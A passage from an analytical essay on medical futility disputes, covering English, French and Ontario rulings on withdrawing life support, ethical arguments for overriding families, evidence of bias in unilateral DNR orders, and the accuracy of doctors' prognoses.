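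A hearing could still have been useful. An independent expert could have tested whether Barnor was squeezing his wife's hand in response to her, and the Official Solicitor would have represented him separately from his family and the trust. In *N v ACCG*, Lady Hale said that investigation and negotiation after an application often narrow a dispute or change the care plan. A finding in favour of dialysis might also have led the doctors to reconsider, or helped the family to find another hospital. It would also have weakened the doctors' legal position. Under *James*, doctors who act reasonably breach no duty by withholding treatment that is not in the patient's interests, but they could hardly have relied on that rule after a judge had found that dialysis was in Barnor's interests.

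None of this helps a patient who dies before the hearing. The appeal judges refused to order any treatment in the meantime. Baker said the order would have lasted three days at most, and that fitting another temporary line would have been invasive and risky. He also thought that declaring it unlawful to withhold treatment would amount to compelling the doctors to treat.

These reasons were sensible by late February, but they leave a gap in the ruling. Baker held that a hospital may not pre-empt the court by stopping treatment, but he could not make this hospital restart it, and Barnor had gone 16 days without dialysis when he died. Even in Texas, a hospital must continue life support during the waiting period. The duty to apply would have protected Barnor better if the trust had gone to court in November, when it had all three reports and his line would work for another ten weeks.

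### Which decisions are clinical?

The lead intensive care doctor gave the court several reasons for stopping dialysis. Most of them mixed medical fact with a judgment about what was worth achieving for Barnor:

| Reason for stopping dialysis | Medical claim | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| It could not improve his brain | Almost certainly true | That dialysis is worthwhile only if the patient may recover awareness |
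| It only prolonged his dying, without a quality of life he could experience | He was permanently unaware, which his family disputed | That more life without awareness does not benefit him |
| New lines could cause infection, bleeding and clots | True of such lines generally | That these risks outweigh more weeks or months of life |
| He could not live outside an acute hospital | The specialists agreed | That life confined to a hospital is not worth sustaining |

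Barnor's dialysis was working, so it could only have been futile in the qualitative sense. The *Burke* principle does not make that a purely medical judgment, because the Court of Appeal defined a clinically indicated treatment as one that would provide "overall clinical benefit".

Other refusals rest much more on medical fact. 39 Essex Chambers' *Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust v AS & T* describes a woman whose trust decided in early 2026 that further feeding through a tube in her nose was inappropriate. Her geriatrician told the judge that her gut was swollen and absorbed much less of the feed, which would probably give her diarrhoea when her skin was already broken.

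As a fallback, Mrs Townsend's lawyers argued that if the law does separate clinical decisions from best interests decisions, it needs objective criteria, and a court must be able to check whether a hospital has met them. The appeal judges did not need to rule on this. One workable version would let doctors refuse strictly futile treatment on their own authority, as the critical care societies' 2015 statement does, and would send other disputes to court. A hospital could then not avoid a hearing about dialysis by rewording its notes.

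### Objections to the ruling

Critics object that the ruling treats people unequally. A patient with capacity who wants dialysis that every doctor refuses cannot ask a court to decide whether it is in his best interests. *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?*, a post on the barrister Alex Ruck Keene's blog, Mental Capacity Law and Policy, argues that the ruling is in tension with *N v ACCG*, under which people without capacity should get neither less nor more than others.

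But the ruling gives the incapacitated patient only a hearing, and no greater right to treatment. The extra protection also makes sense, because Barnor could not question the doctors, explain personal values or look for another hospital, as a patient with capacity can. And a patient with capacity is not always as powerless as the objection assumes. The judges in *Burke* said that a doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by stopping tube feeding the patient wanted would be guilty of murder.

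The blog's better point is that Baker stated his principle too broadly. Taken literally, the principle that all decisions about incapacitated adults must follow their best interests would cover even whether the NHS pays for a cancer drug. A judge cannot sensibly decide that by looking at one patient, because the money would otherwise be spent on treating someone else. But Barnor's case was not about funding, so the Supreme Court could narrow the principle and still uphold the result.

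Lawyers have also criticised Baker's use of precedent. The law firm Weightmans was surprised that nobody cited *AVS*, a 2011 Court of Appeal decision about an operation that no available doctor would perform. The judges in that case treated the patient's best interests as an academic question. Capsticks' *Clinical decisions versus best interests* warns that Baker's ruling appears to conflate clinical decisions with best-interests decisions and may send more disputes to court. Capsticks represented the trust, but other critics share the concern.

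Green Templeton College's *Decision making about life sustaining treatment for patients with severe brain injury* (2026), which followed a workshop that month, adds practical objections: court cases take up clinicians' time and cause them stress, courts are slow, and the process could distort decisions. A doctor who dreads a hearing might continue treatment that is hurting a patient, or never start treatment that would be hard to stop. Baker expected judges to decide many cases quickly, and to agree with the doctors in perhaps most of them. That would reduce the burden, but also give critics more reason to question whether the hearings are worthwhile.

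Baker acknowledged arguments for a different approach and suggested that a revised code of practice under the Act might adopt one. Mental Capacity Law and Policy doubts this, because the Supreme Court held in *Y* that a code can reflect the law but not create it.

The UK Supreme Court will now decide this question. It gave the trust permission to appeal on 29 June 2026 and will hear the case on 12 and 13 January 2027 (*Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust*, 2026). It will also hear Mrs Townsend's cross-appeal, which challenges the refusal to order treatment before the hearing, so the judges may say what doctors must do while a court is deciding.

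### Two rulings on tube feeding

A doctor's prognosis does not settle what is in a patient's best interests. YD, a 60-year-old man, had a brain haemorrhage in October 2024 that left him with a prolonged disorder of consciousness. His doctors agreed that he had no realistic prospect of regaining awareness. In *The Hillingdon Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v YD & Others*, the trust asked the Court of Protection for permission to stop tube feeding him. His two partners, who were at his bedside every day, opposed the request, as did the Official Solicitor. The judge refused permission, according to PILA's *Court of Protection of England & Wales Refuses Withdrawal of Life Support* (2025).

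FHR, a 28-year-old man, had been in a prolonged disorder of consciousness since a suicide attempt in January 2020. After a four-day hearing, Mr Justice McKendrick ruled on 26 August 2026 that tube feeding was not in FHR's best interests, according to Solicitor News' *Court Rules Treatment Should Stop for Man in Prolonged Disorder of Consciousness*. Solicitors Journal's *NHS North East London ICB v FHR* describes the proceedings as protracted and highly contested.

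FHR had been in this state for more than six years, and YD for less than one. The longer period may have made FHR's prognosis more certain, but YD's doctors already agreed on his. Under *James*, a judge must also consider what each man would have wanted, so courts can properly reach different decisions about two patients with similar brain damage.

YD's case is also good evidence for Baker's rule. If the trust had called tube feeding clinically inappropriate, as Barnor's trust did with dialysis, a judge who followed *Re AA* would have said there was nothing to decide. The trust could then have stopped feeding YD, even though in the actual case a judge heard the evidence and decided that feeding should continue. The case also shows that a court can affect the outcome without compelling anyone, provided doctors ask the court before they stop treatment.

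### A written request for life support

A French patient known as A.M. had left a handwritten directive, unlike YD, whose wishes the judge had to infer. A.M. wrote it in June 2020, after his mother's death, asking to be kept alive, "even artificially", if he permanently lost consciousness and could no longer communicate with his family. He accepted resuscitation and breathing support, and said that his wishes should apply even in a coma that doctors judged irreversible. In *Affaire Medmoune c. France*, the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously on 5 February 2026 that doctors had not breached his right to life by overriding this request.

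In May 2022 a van that A.M., 44, was repairing ran him over. His heart stopped, and his brain went without oxygen for seven minutes. On 1 June his doctors in Valenciennes decided to stop life support, writing that he had left no advance directive. His family then produced one in court, and a judicial panel in Lille suspended the decision because the doctors had ignored his wishes.

The doctors repeated the process, running more tests, holding four meetings and consulting specialists from outside the hospital. All 21 people at the last meeting, 11 of them doctors, thought the directive was inappropriate. On 15 July the hospital decided again to stop treatment. The family lost in court in Lille, before France's constitutional court, and before its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État. Doctors stopped treatment on 26 December, and A.M. died that day.

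French law forbids "unreasonable obstinacy" in treatment. Doctors may stop treatment that is useless or disproportionate, or that only keeps the patient alive artificially. A patient's advance directive normally binds them, but they may set it aside if it is "manifestly inappropriate" or does not fit the patient's medical situation.

In *Medmoune v France*, the Strasbourg judges applied a test from *Lambert and Others v France* (2015). Vincent Lambert had suffered severe brain damage in a road accident. His wife supported a decision to stop his tube feeding, but his parents fought it. The court found no violation after considering the legal framework, consultation and access to a court, as it later did in Charlie Gard's case. Consultation includes taking account of the patient's earlier wishes. The court leaves each country considerable freedom over how to balance life against autonomy and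 dignity. According to Tan (2026), *Medmoune* was the first case in which it applied these principles to a patient who had asked for treatment to continue.

The judges relied on several safeguards in French law:

- Before rejecting a directive, the doctor in charge must consult the care team and at least one other doctor who is neither the doctor's superior nor subordinate.
- The doctor must record the reasons and tell the family, or a person the patient chose.
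- The family can ask an administrative judge to suspend the decision. The judge should rule within 48 hours and can order an expert medical report.

They also noted that A.M.'s doctors had met his family eight times before the second decision. The first safeguard is weak by itself, because the consultant can come from the same hospital and the doctor in charge does not have to follow the advice. A.M.'s hospital did much more than the minimum. Access to a judge was the most valuable protection, since it led to the hospital's mistake about the directive being corrected within a week.

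The judges were less convincing on his family's main complaint, that the doctors had rejected his wishes as unreasonable. His directive asked that he be kept alive if he became permanently unconscious. The doctors replied, in part, that treatment was only keeping him alive, with no prospect of improvement. By that reasoning, the condition the directive was meant to cover was a reason to ignore it.

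The French constitutional court had defended the power to override directives because people write them before they face the situation. This is a fair reason for caution, but it applies to every directive, including those that refuse treatment. It is also less persuasive in the case of a man who had watched his mother's illness and described his own later condition quite accurately.

The Conseil d'État had a better argument. It held that permanent unconsciousness alone cannot justify stopping treatment, and pointed to A.M.'s worsening bedsores, severe muscle loss, and inability to leave intensive care, none of which his directive mentioned. But in a deep coma he probably could not feel them, and a man who wanted to live even without awareness might well have accepted them.

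A.M.'s family had to start the court cases. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Withdrawing clinically inappropriate life-sustaining treatment* notes that the Strasbourg judges accepted this because there was a way to challenge the decision. So European human rights law probably does not require the NHS to bring these cases, although Baker held that English law does. But European human rights law sets only a minimum, and a country can give patients more protection. French families have one advantage over Barnor's family, because a French judge can suspend a decision to stop treatment. A.M. stayed on his ventilator for more than five months after the second decision while the courts considered it.

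### Ontario's tribunal

In Ontario, doctors have to start the case, which goes to a tribunal that hears cases sooner than most courts. The system became well known through *Cuthbertson v Rasouli*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2013. Hassan Rasouli had an operation in Toronto in 2010 to remove a benign brain tumour, and an infection afterwards caused severe brain damage. His doctors wanted to stop his ventilator, but his wife would not agree.

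The judges held, by five votes to two, that withdrawing life support counts as "treatment" under Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, so doctors need consent for it. Doctors who think a surrogate is wrong to refuse can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal that includes lawyers, psychiatrists and members of the public. The board must begin its hearing within seven days of the application and decide within a day of the hearing's end. Either side can then appeal to a court.

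The board asks whether the surrogate has followed the statute. A surrogate must respect any wish that the patient expressed while capable, if it applies to the circumstances. Otherwise, the surrogate must act in the patient's best interests, which include the patient's values and whether treatment is likely to improve the patient's condition. A directive like A.M.'s would therefore carry much more weight in Ontario than it did in France, though the board could still ask whether A.M. had foreseen circumstances like his. If the board finds that the surrogate has not followed the statute, it can direct the surrogate to consent to the withdrawal.

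Ontario law largely avoids the problem that Baker left open because it starts from the opposite assumption. Under *James*, an English doctor needs a justification for giving treatment, so a family that wants it to continue may need an order that no court will make. In Ontario, a doctor needs consent to stop treatment, and the ventilator stays on until the surrogate or the board agrees. The two dissenting judges objected that a right to refuse treatment does not include a right to insist on it. The majority was interpreting Ontario's statute, so its decision does not bind provinces with different laws.

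However, the *Rasouli* ruling might not have kept Barnor on dialysis. It concerned a ventilator that was already running, whereas Barnor's doctors would have had to fit a new line. A rule that requires consent to stop treatment does not clearly oblige a doctor to perform a new procedure.

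## What could justify overriding a family?

Doctors in Ontario need consent to stop a ventilator and doctors in Texas do not, but both can give the same four reasons for stopping it. Treatment may be hurting the patient, or it may require doctors to act against their professional ethics. The family may be demanding treatment the patient would have refused, or the money and staff might do more good elsewhere. These reasons apply to different patients, and not all of the reasons justify ending treatment that another hospital is willing to provide.

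### Treatment is hurting the patient

The harm argument has three premises:

1. The treatment makes the patient suffer.
2. The patient gains too little from it to make up for the suffering.
3. Nobody may make a person suffer who cannot consent, unless that person gains enough in return.

If all three are true, doctors should stop, whatever the family wants.

The third premise is hard to reject, because a surrogate's authority exists to protect the patient. The argument also counts against a transfer, as in Charlie Gard's case. Even Robert Truog, a leading critic of the Texas law, thinks hospitals do too little for patients in pain. In *Medical Futility* (2009), he wants them to challenge relatives who insist on painful treatment and, if necessary, seek a new surrogate.

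But Truog also points out that many patients in futility disputes are unlikely to feel pain because they are severely brain-damaged or deeply sedated. He describes an inconsistency in his own intensive care unit. When a child arrives, doctors assure the parents that drugs will control any suffering. Weeks later, they may recommend ending life support because the child "has already suffered so much". Both statements could be honest if the drugs failed to control the suffering, but then the doctors should be able to say when and how the child suffered.

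The harm argument therefore covers patients who are aware enough to suffer and whose pain doctors cannot control. An example is a dying man who struggles whenever a nurse clears his airway and cannot understand why she is doing it. If sedation ends his distress, his doctors need another reason to stop the ventilator.

Some doctors appeal to dignity to justify ending life support when the patient feels nothing. A person can be wronged without knowing it, for example if someone photographs an unconscious patient for amusement. But that is wrong largely because the patient would have objected. A woman who had asked for a ventilator would not have objected to being on one, so the appeal to dignity depends mostly on what the patient wanted.

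### Doctors should not have to act against their professional ethics

The argument from professional integrity is about the doctors:

1. Medicine has purposes of its own, such as curing illness and relieving suffering.
2. Keeping this patient alive serves none of them.
3. Nobody should force doctors to use their skills against the purposes of their profession.

The doctors may therefore refuse to continue.

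This argument can cover patients who feel nothing, and it matches what doctors do with other treatments. ECMO, a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs, can keep almost anyone alive. If the patient's organs could not recover, Truog would refuse it and might not mention it to the family. He thinks decisions about ventilators require a more careful process, because many people would value life on a ventilator, whereas life on ECMO is essentially life under general anaesthetic. But a family that values life without awareness could also value life on ECMO. In Smith's podcast episode *Unilateral DNR*, Will Parker, an intensive care doctor in Chicago, suggests that doctors withhold some treatments more freely than others for cultural and historical reasons, not necessarily ethical ones.

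Treating such patients also distresses staff. Truog quotes a nurse who compared her job to "keeping dead people alive" and dreaded coming to work. Hospitals should take this distress seriously, but it does not prove that the treatment is wrong. In 1975, Karen Ann Quinlan's doctors were equally convinced that medical ethics forbade removing her ventilator.

The second premise is also more contested within medicine than the argument assumes. Defenders of the Texas Act appeal to professional values such as sparing patients harm and avoiding "unseemly" care, but Kapottos and Youngner, in *The Texas Advanced Directive Law*, object that the law applies these values incompletely. In the 2004 Texas survey, hospitals often continued treatment they could lawfully have stopped, so at least some of their doctors presumably did not think continuing was a serious breach of ethics.

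Even if every premise is true, it follows only that these doctors may step aside. In *Conscientious Non-objection in Intensive Care*, Dominic Wilkinson considers the reverse case, in which a doctor objects to withdrawing treatment. He once proposed that such a doctor could leave the case if a colleague took over, so that the patient kept the option of withdrawal. He now argues that clinicians should not object at all. His earlier proposal works equally well for a doctor who objects to continuing treatment. Once another hospital offers to take the patient, nobody is forcing the first doctors to continue, so their integrity gives them no reason to block the transfer.

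If nobody else will take over the patient's care, someone has to continue treatment against their conscience or the patient will die. Integrity is still a serious reason to stop, but doctors have to weigh it against the patient's life.

### The family is not asking for what the patient wanted

A third argument questions the surrogate's authority:

1. A surrogate for an adult speaks on the patient's behalf and should follow the patient's known wishes.
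2. There is good evidence that this patient would have refused the treatment.
3. The surrogate demands it anyway.

The surrogate's demand therefore has no authority, and doctors should follow the patient's wishes.

The patient's own wishes are the strongest of the four arguments when there is good evidence of them, because doctors do not have to put their own values above the family's. They also rule out a transfer to another hospital. But this argument doesn't apply to young children or to adults who never formed a view, and good evidence is rare. Courtwright, Brackett and colleagues (2015), in *Experience with a hospital policy on not offering cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, studied 134 disputes over CPR at Massachusetts General Hospital. More than half of the patients had formally appointed someone to decide for them, but only three had a living will. In most cases, then, the best evidence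 of what the patient wanted comes from the relatives whom the doctors want to overrule.

Surrogates often guess wrong about what patients want, but an average error rate does not show that a particular daughter is wrong, or that her father would have wanted less treatment than she requests.

Doctors who cite a patient's wishes to override a family must also accept those wishes when they support the family. The Neurocritical Care Society's *Medical Futility* (2024) describes a comatose 78-year-old woman with catastrophic brain damage, whose family wanted every treatment. Further conversations revealed that she had wanted more time alive "no matter the cost". Her doctors still requested a do-not-resuscitate order without the family's agreement. She received a tracheostomy and a feeding tube, and left for a rehabilitation facility. The doctors may have had other grounds for the order, but they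 could not justify it by saying that the family had misunderstood her wishes.

### The money and staff would do more good elsewhere

The resource argument accepts that treatment may benefit the patient:

1. No health system can provide every treatment that might help someone.
2. The resources that keep this patient alive would do much more good for other people.
3. It is fair to withhold a small benefit from one person to give others a much larger one.

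The health system may therefore stop paying for the treatment.

The argument from cost is about rationing, not futility. It could apply to a fully conscious patient who is enjoying life, if the treatment costs enough, but it gives no reason to block a transfer that somebody else pays for. In *Current controversies and irresolvable disagreement* (2019), Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu discuss Vincent Lambert, the French patient whose family fought over his tube feeding. They argue that resource allocation was the issue that most needed scrutiny, although the public argument was about something else. Prince and colleagues report a similar view, that poor value for money is the strongest reason to withdraw treatment.

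In 2007, Truog accepted that expense could be a legitimate reason to stop treating Emilio, a baby in Austin, though Emilio's doctors denied that money had influenced them. First Things' *NEJM Commentary Against Futile Care Theory* (2007) quotes Truog's complaint that the United States had no systematic way to allocate resources. By 2009 he was calling futility a "back-door" form of rationing. He wrote that few doctors would object if a dying patient demanded vitamin C, though it would be as useless as an expensive transplant.

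He also thought it unfair to start with dying patients from marginalised families. The cancer drug Avastin could cost $100,000 a year and gave patients with advanced colon cancer a few more months at best, yet its American sales reached $2.3 billion in 2007.

Truog's evidence that stopping futile treatment saves little comes partly from SUPPORT, a study of more than 4,000 critically ill patients. Doctors could identify 115 who had less than a 1% chance of surviving two months. Stopping their treatment at once would have saved $1.2 million, or about $10,000 each, and most of that would have come from 12 patients. The savings would have been small because most of the 115 died within five days. Patients in the best-known court cases often live for months, and their treatment can cost far more. Even so, it would take about 96 cases like Tinslee Lewis's, at $24 million each, to equal one year's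 American sales of Avastin.

A fair rationing rule would have to be public and apply to every patient, including those whose families never argue. It would also need some assurance that the savings reach other patients. A national health service with a fixed budget can give that assurance more easily than an American hospital, where the savings may go to an insurer.

### The case for leaving the decision to the family

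In an essay for KevinMD, Thaddeus Pope describes sitting on a seven-member hospital committee whose decision had to be unanimous. The other six members, all hospital employees, had voted to support the doctor, so Pope's vote would decide whether the patient lived. The family understood the prognosis and was faithful to the patient. They explained that their culture and religion required the treatment. Pope concluded that "they were not wrong", but had different values. He doesn't say how he voted, but says he now demands even stronger justification before overriding a surrogate.

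Wilkinson and Savulescu try to make this idea more precise. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) argues against requiring doctors to agree among themselves before limiting treatment. If at least one member of the team supports an option after careful thought, it argues, the patient's values should decide. Wilkinson and Savulescu later applied the idea of reasonable disagreement to Charlie Gard's case. *Dealing With Conflicts in Medical Decisions* objects that this test depends on disagreement among doctors and gives too little weight to what parents say. A family whose values no doctor on the team shares would have no protection.

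The best reply to the argument from disagreement comes from *How should we decide how to treat the child*, which points out that reasonable disagreement is not by itself a reason to defer to parents. This is correct, because disagreement is equally a reason to doubt the parents. The decision has to rest on something else. For an adult, it can rest on the patient's own values. For a child who is not suffering, it could plausibly rest on the parents' responsibility for the child's upbringing, but that reason is much weaker if the child is in pain.

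Religious families may believe they have a duty to sustain a patient's life even when the patient has no awareness or hope of recovery. Doctors can reply that a believer's duty does not bind everyone else, and that the patient, not just the family, must share the faith. These are good reasons for a doctor to withdraw from the case, but they give little reason to stop treatment that a devout patient wanted and another doctor will give.

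Doctors also respond unevenly to religious reasons. In a survey that Gina Piscitello, a palliative care doctor at the University of Pittsburgh, presented in *Disparities in Clinician Decisions to Withhold and Withdraw Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2024), doctors were more willing to accommodate a family that mentioned its Orthodox Jewish community (85% versus 70%) or said the patient's faith forbade stopping (65% versus 46%). It made no clear difference if the family expected divine healing (50% versus 46%). Perhaps doctors see a miracle as a mistaken prediction and a religious rule as a value, but either way a family's success may depend on how it describes its faith.

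Disability groups object to outsiders judging which lives are worth prolonging. Robert Fine, a main author of the Texas Act, defended it in print, and the disability-rights organisation Not Dead Yet published a reply by the activist Bob Kafka. Interviews with clinicians suggest the worry is realistic. In Piscitello, Lopez Wolwowicz and colleagues' *The Influence of Hospital Policies on Clinicians’ Decisions to Withhold or Withdraw* (2025), a nurse said that families were often content if the patient could open their eyes and see their grandchildren, while staff asked whether that was "a suitable quality of life".

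This objection is decisive when doctors count paralysis or dependence against a patient, as Michael Hickson's doctor allegedly did. It is weaker for permanently unconscious patients, because they have no experience of their own lives for outsiders to misjudge. Disability groups also disagree about the Texas Act, which some have supported.

Some families also have historical reasons to mistrust doctors. The Neurocritical Care Society mentions the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Truog thinks most futility disputes involve marginalised families who have been denied useful care before, or believe they have. Parker calls such families' mistrust "earned distrust". Some of his patients' families fear that staff will let their relative die and give the organs to rich patients.

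A doctor can fairly answer that past abuse does not make today's prognosis wrong, but it does give families good reason to want a judge who does not work for the hospital. Better communication may not end these disputes, because some families have different values. Moorman (2019), in *Racial-Ethnic Disparities in Attitudes Toward Passive and Active Euthanasia*, analysed a survey of 1,832 Americans. White respondents had a 63% chance of broadly approving of euthanasia, which in this study included stopping treatment, compared with 49% for Hispanic and 40% for Black respondents. Trust in healthcare providers did not explain the gap.

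Finally, death is irreversible, so doctors cannot correct a mistaken decision to stop treatment, whereas if they wrongly continue, they can still stop later. Erin DeMartino, an intensive care doctor at the Mayo Clinic, says on Smith's podcast that she has seen patients regain a pulse after colleagues had judged CPR strictly futile, and that some left hospital alive. However, nobody can undo weeks of pain either, and if doctors had to be certain before stopping, they could never stop. Irreversibility is a reason to wait while more time could still correct a mistake, provided that the patient is comfortable.

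### Do hospitals overrule some families more than others?

The best-known evidence concerns unilateral do-not-resuscitate orders, which doctors write without needing consent from the patient or surrogate. Piscitello and colleagues (2023) reviewed the records of 1,473 intensive care patients at two academic medical centres in the Chicago area between April 2020 and April 2021. According to *Ethical Concerns with Unilateral Do Not Resuscitate Orders*, 41% had a do-not-resuscitate order and 3%, about 44 patients, had a unilateral one. About 10% of Spanish speakers had a unilateral order, and they were still more likely to have one after the researchers adjusted for how ill patients were. The rate was also higher for Black patients, according to the notes to Smith's podcast.

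The orders all appeared to meet the hospitals' strict test, which required that CPR could not work. Piscitello recalls that only one of the patients survived to leave hospital. So the doctors probably did not deny many Spanish speakers a treatment that would have saved them. But Piscitello had also seen equally ill patients who did not speak Spanish and had no such order. Staff may have struggled to reach families or find an interpreter, or they may have been biased.

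Some of the difference could also come from how doctors record their decisions. Parker often tells families that he will not attempt CPR, and if nobody objects, a junior doctor enters an ordinary do-not-resuscitate order. When one such patient improved and Parker lifted the order, the man's wife said she had never wanted the order. If a language barrier prevents doctors from discussing the decision with the family, they may record the same decision as unilateral for a Spanish speaker and as ordinary for an English speaker.

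A higher rate of unilateral orders in one group of patients does not prove that doctors treat that group's refusals differently. Suppose doctors propose a do-not-resuscitate order for 100 patients in each of two groups, and ten families refuse in the first group but 30 in the second. If doctors override half of the refusals in each group, they will write five unilateral orders in the first and 15 in the second.

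Studies of ordinary decisions suggest that minority families agree to limits on treatment less often, although these studies do not record who refused what. Raymond-King, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Race and Ethnicity and Early Do Not Attempt Resuscitation Orders*, found that among 93,843 patients who had a cardiac arrest in hospital, Black, Hispanic and Native American patients were less likely than white patients to have an early order against further resuscitation. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*, a study of 4,121 people with severe brain injuries, the adjusted odds of withdrawing treatment were 51% lower for Black patients and 41% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. Moin, Okin and colleagues, in *Code status orders in patients admitted to the intensive care unit*, found that COVID-19 patients who preferred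 a language other than English were more likely to remain on full resuscitation.

A fairer test compares only the cases in which a family refused. At Massachusetts General, 89 patients or surrogates still wanted CPR after an ethics consultation. The committee recommended withholding it from 26 of 33 nonwhite patients (79%) and 41 of 56 white patients (73%). Courtwright and colleagues found no significant link between the committee's recommendation and the patient's race, age or previous independence. But with so few cases, the true rate for nonwhite patients could be from about 13 percentage points lower to 24 points higher than the rate for white patients. The study also can't detect bias in which cases doctors dispute, because it covers only disputes that had already reached the committee. Nonwhite patients made up 39% of the CPR disputes but 23% of the committee's other consultations.

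The evidence on disability has the same weakness. Researchers who analysed the records of 1.7 million patients at 825 American hospitals found that people with Down syndrome and COVID-19 were six times as likely to have a do-not-resuscitate order as similar patients without Down syndrome (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The result is alarming enough to investigate, but it does not show how often doctors overruled anyone, because doctors may have pressed for these orders or guardians may have asked for them.

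To find bias, hospitals would have to record every refusal and what the doctors did next. Piscitello's review of hospital policies found that only 3% recommended collecting data that could reveal such disparities, while 47% included clinicians' value judgments. Even with unbiased doctors, the rule would burden minority families more if those families refused more often, because doctors would overrule them more often.

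### Who should decide?

The right decision-maker depends on why doctors want to stop:

| Reason for stopping | Question in dispute | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment cannot have its intended effect | A medical fact | The doctor, after a second opinion |
| Treatment is hurting the patient | Whether the patient suffers, and whether more life is worth it to them | A court or tribunal with independent medical evidence |
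| Treatment violates professional ethics | Whether these doctors must take part | Each doctor, but only about their own involvement |
| The patient would have refused | What the patient said and valued | A court or tribunal that can direct or replace the surrogate |
| Resources would do more good elsewhere | How to share a limited budget | A public body, through rules that apply to everyone |

If a doctor appeals to professional ethics to end life support and no other doctor will take over, that choice determines whether the patient lives, so a court or tribunal should make it. A tribunal like Ontario's suits these cases better than an ordinary lawsuit because they need to be decided quickly.

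A hospital committee is still useful as an earlier check. At Massachusetts General, the committee sided with the family in 22 of the 89 unresolved disputes. None of those 22 patients died during that hospital stay, and nearly three-quarters were alive 90 days later. The committee, though made up of hospital insiders, recognized that the doctors had been too ready to rule out CPR for these patients.

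But that doesn't make insiders suitable final judges. Truog reports that the committee at Baylor in Texas agreed with the doctors in 43 of 47 cases over two years. He suspects a hospital committee would also have sided with Quinlan's doctors, but her parents could go to court. He considers replacing hospital committees with panels of local people who have no ties to the hospital, but doubts they would improve much on the courts.

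The policy that Truog helped write at Children's Hospital Boston combines committee review with access to a judge. If the committee supports withdrawing life support, the hospital tells the parents that they can seek a court order to prevent it, and offers to pay for a lawyer if they cannot afford one. By 2009 the hospital had used the policy several times without having to override a family, though it kept no precise records. Sometimes the doctors decided that refusing treatment would do more harm than continuing it, and sometimes the parents were relieved that someone else had made the decision.

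## How accurate are predictions that treatment will fail?

A doctor who says treatment will fail may mean that the patient will die anyway, will survive in a very poor condition, or would not have wanted the result. Each prediction needs its own test, because a doctor can be good at one and bad at another. All are hard to test when doctors act on them, because the patient dies once life support stops and nobody learns what would have happened otherwise.

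### Patients whose doctors called treatment futile

For three months from December 2011, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked 36 intensive care specialists every day which of their patients were receiving futile treatment. *The frequency and cost of treatment perceived to be futile* (Huynh, Kleerup and colleagues, 2013) reports that the specialists named 123 of 1,136 patients. Of these, 84 died in hospital and 20 more died within six months. The other 19, about 15%, were still alive at six months, all in very poor health.

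The specialists may have been right about some of the 19 survivors. They could give several reasons for calling treatment futile, and they said that death was imminent for only 45 of the 123 patients. They said that 37 were permanently unconscious, and they would have been right about any of those who survived without waking. Some of the 104 patients who died had moved to palliative care, so their deaths do not show that treatment would have failed.

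The same study also surveyed 14 trainee specialists, and *Differences Between Attendings’ and Fellows’ Perceptions of Futile Treatment* (Neville, Wiley and colleagues, 2015) reports the results. The groups in this table overlap. The last row comes from subtracting the patients whom both doctors named from all those whom trainees named.

| Who called treatment futile | Patients | Died within six months | Alive at six months |
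|---|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist | 123 | 104 (85%) | 19 |
| Trainee | 161 | 99 (61%) | 62 |
| Both | 76 | 66 (87%) | 10 |
| Trainee but not senior specialist | 85 | 33 (39%) | 52 |

When only the trainee thought treatment was futile, most of the patients lived for at least six months. Trainees became more likely to call treatment futile by their second day on duty, and senior specialists by their fourth.

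The critical care societies' 2015 procedure requires a second opinion. Based on these figures, a senior specialist who reviewed the trainees' judgments would have disagreed about many patients who went on to live. But when a trainee agreed with a senior specialist's judgment, the death rate rose only from 85% to 87%. A second opinion therefore seems most useful when it comes from someone at least as experienced as the first doctor, preferably from outside the team.

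More patients survived in a French study, *What are the characteristics that lead physicians to perceive an ICU stay* (Quenot, Large and colleagues, 2019). Doctors in four intensive care units judged 155 of 1,075 stays to be of no benefit to the patient, but 70 of those 155 patients left hospital alive. The doctors made these judgments within two or three days of admission, often because the patient already had a poor quality of life or was unlikely to regain independence. Either reason could still hold for a patient who left hospital alive. Doctors withheld or withdrew treatment from 115 of the 155, so more might have survived with full treatment.

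### Why a high score can mean little

Other studies report how often doctors' predictions were correct. *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 312 patients in Shanghai. Within a day of each patient's admission, doctors and nurses predicted whether the patient would be alive on day 28. The doctors were right 90.1% of the time and the nurses 64.4%. The doctors' score is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients died, because in a unit where 85% of patients survive, someone who predicted survival for everybody would be right 85% of the time.

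*Doctors and nurses subjective predictions of 6-month outcome* covers 52 people with bleeding in the brain. Staff made 324 early predictions of whether a patient would have a good outcome after six months, defined as moderate disability at worst. They were right 68% of the time. But 67% of the patients had a poor outcome, so predicting a poor outcome for everyone would have been right about as often. This comparison is approximate because some patients received more predictions than others. When staff predicted the exact level of disability on a seven-level scale, they were right 29% of the time.

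Doctors are worse still at predicting how survivors will feel about their lives. In Geneva, doctors and nurses made daily predictions about 521 intensive care patients, and researchers telephoned the survivors six months later. Doctors had at some point considered treatment futile for some of these survivors because of their future quality of life, but only 9% of that group said their quality of life was bad, according to Relias Media's *Prediction of Medical Futility By Nurses vs Doctors*. For the nurses' predictions, the figure was 15%. Of the 24 survivors who called their quality of life bad, doctors had considered treatment futile on that ground for only one.

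Patients who could not manage a telephone interview may have been worse off than those who answered, so the true figure could be higher than 9%. The patients also had six months to adapt, and the doctors may have predicted their disabilities correctly but misjudged how the patients would feel about them. Even so, the result gives doctors a strong reason not to rely on their own sense of what kind of life would be bearable.

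### Predictions made too early

Outcomes after brain injury are especially hard to predict in the first days. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a 2026 review of research on severe brain injury, cites a study of patients who arrived with the lowest possible score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard bedside measure of consciousness. Six months later, 14.5% of them had a favourable outcome. The review also mentions patients who survived and recovered well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow for organ donation. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours before deciding to withdraw treatment.

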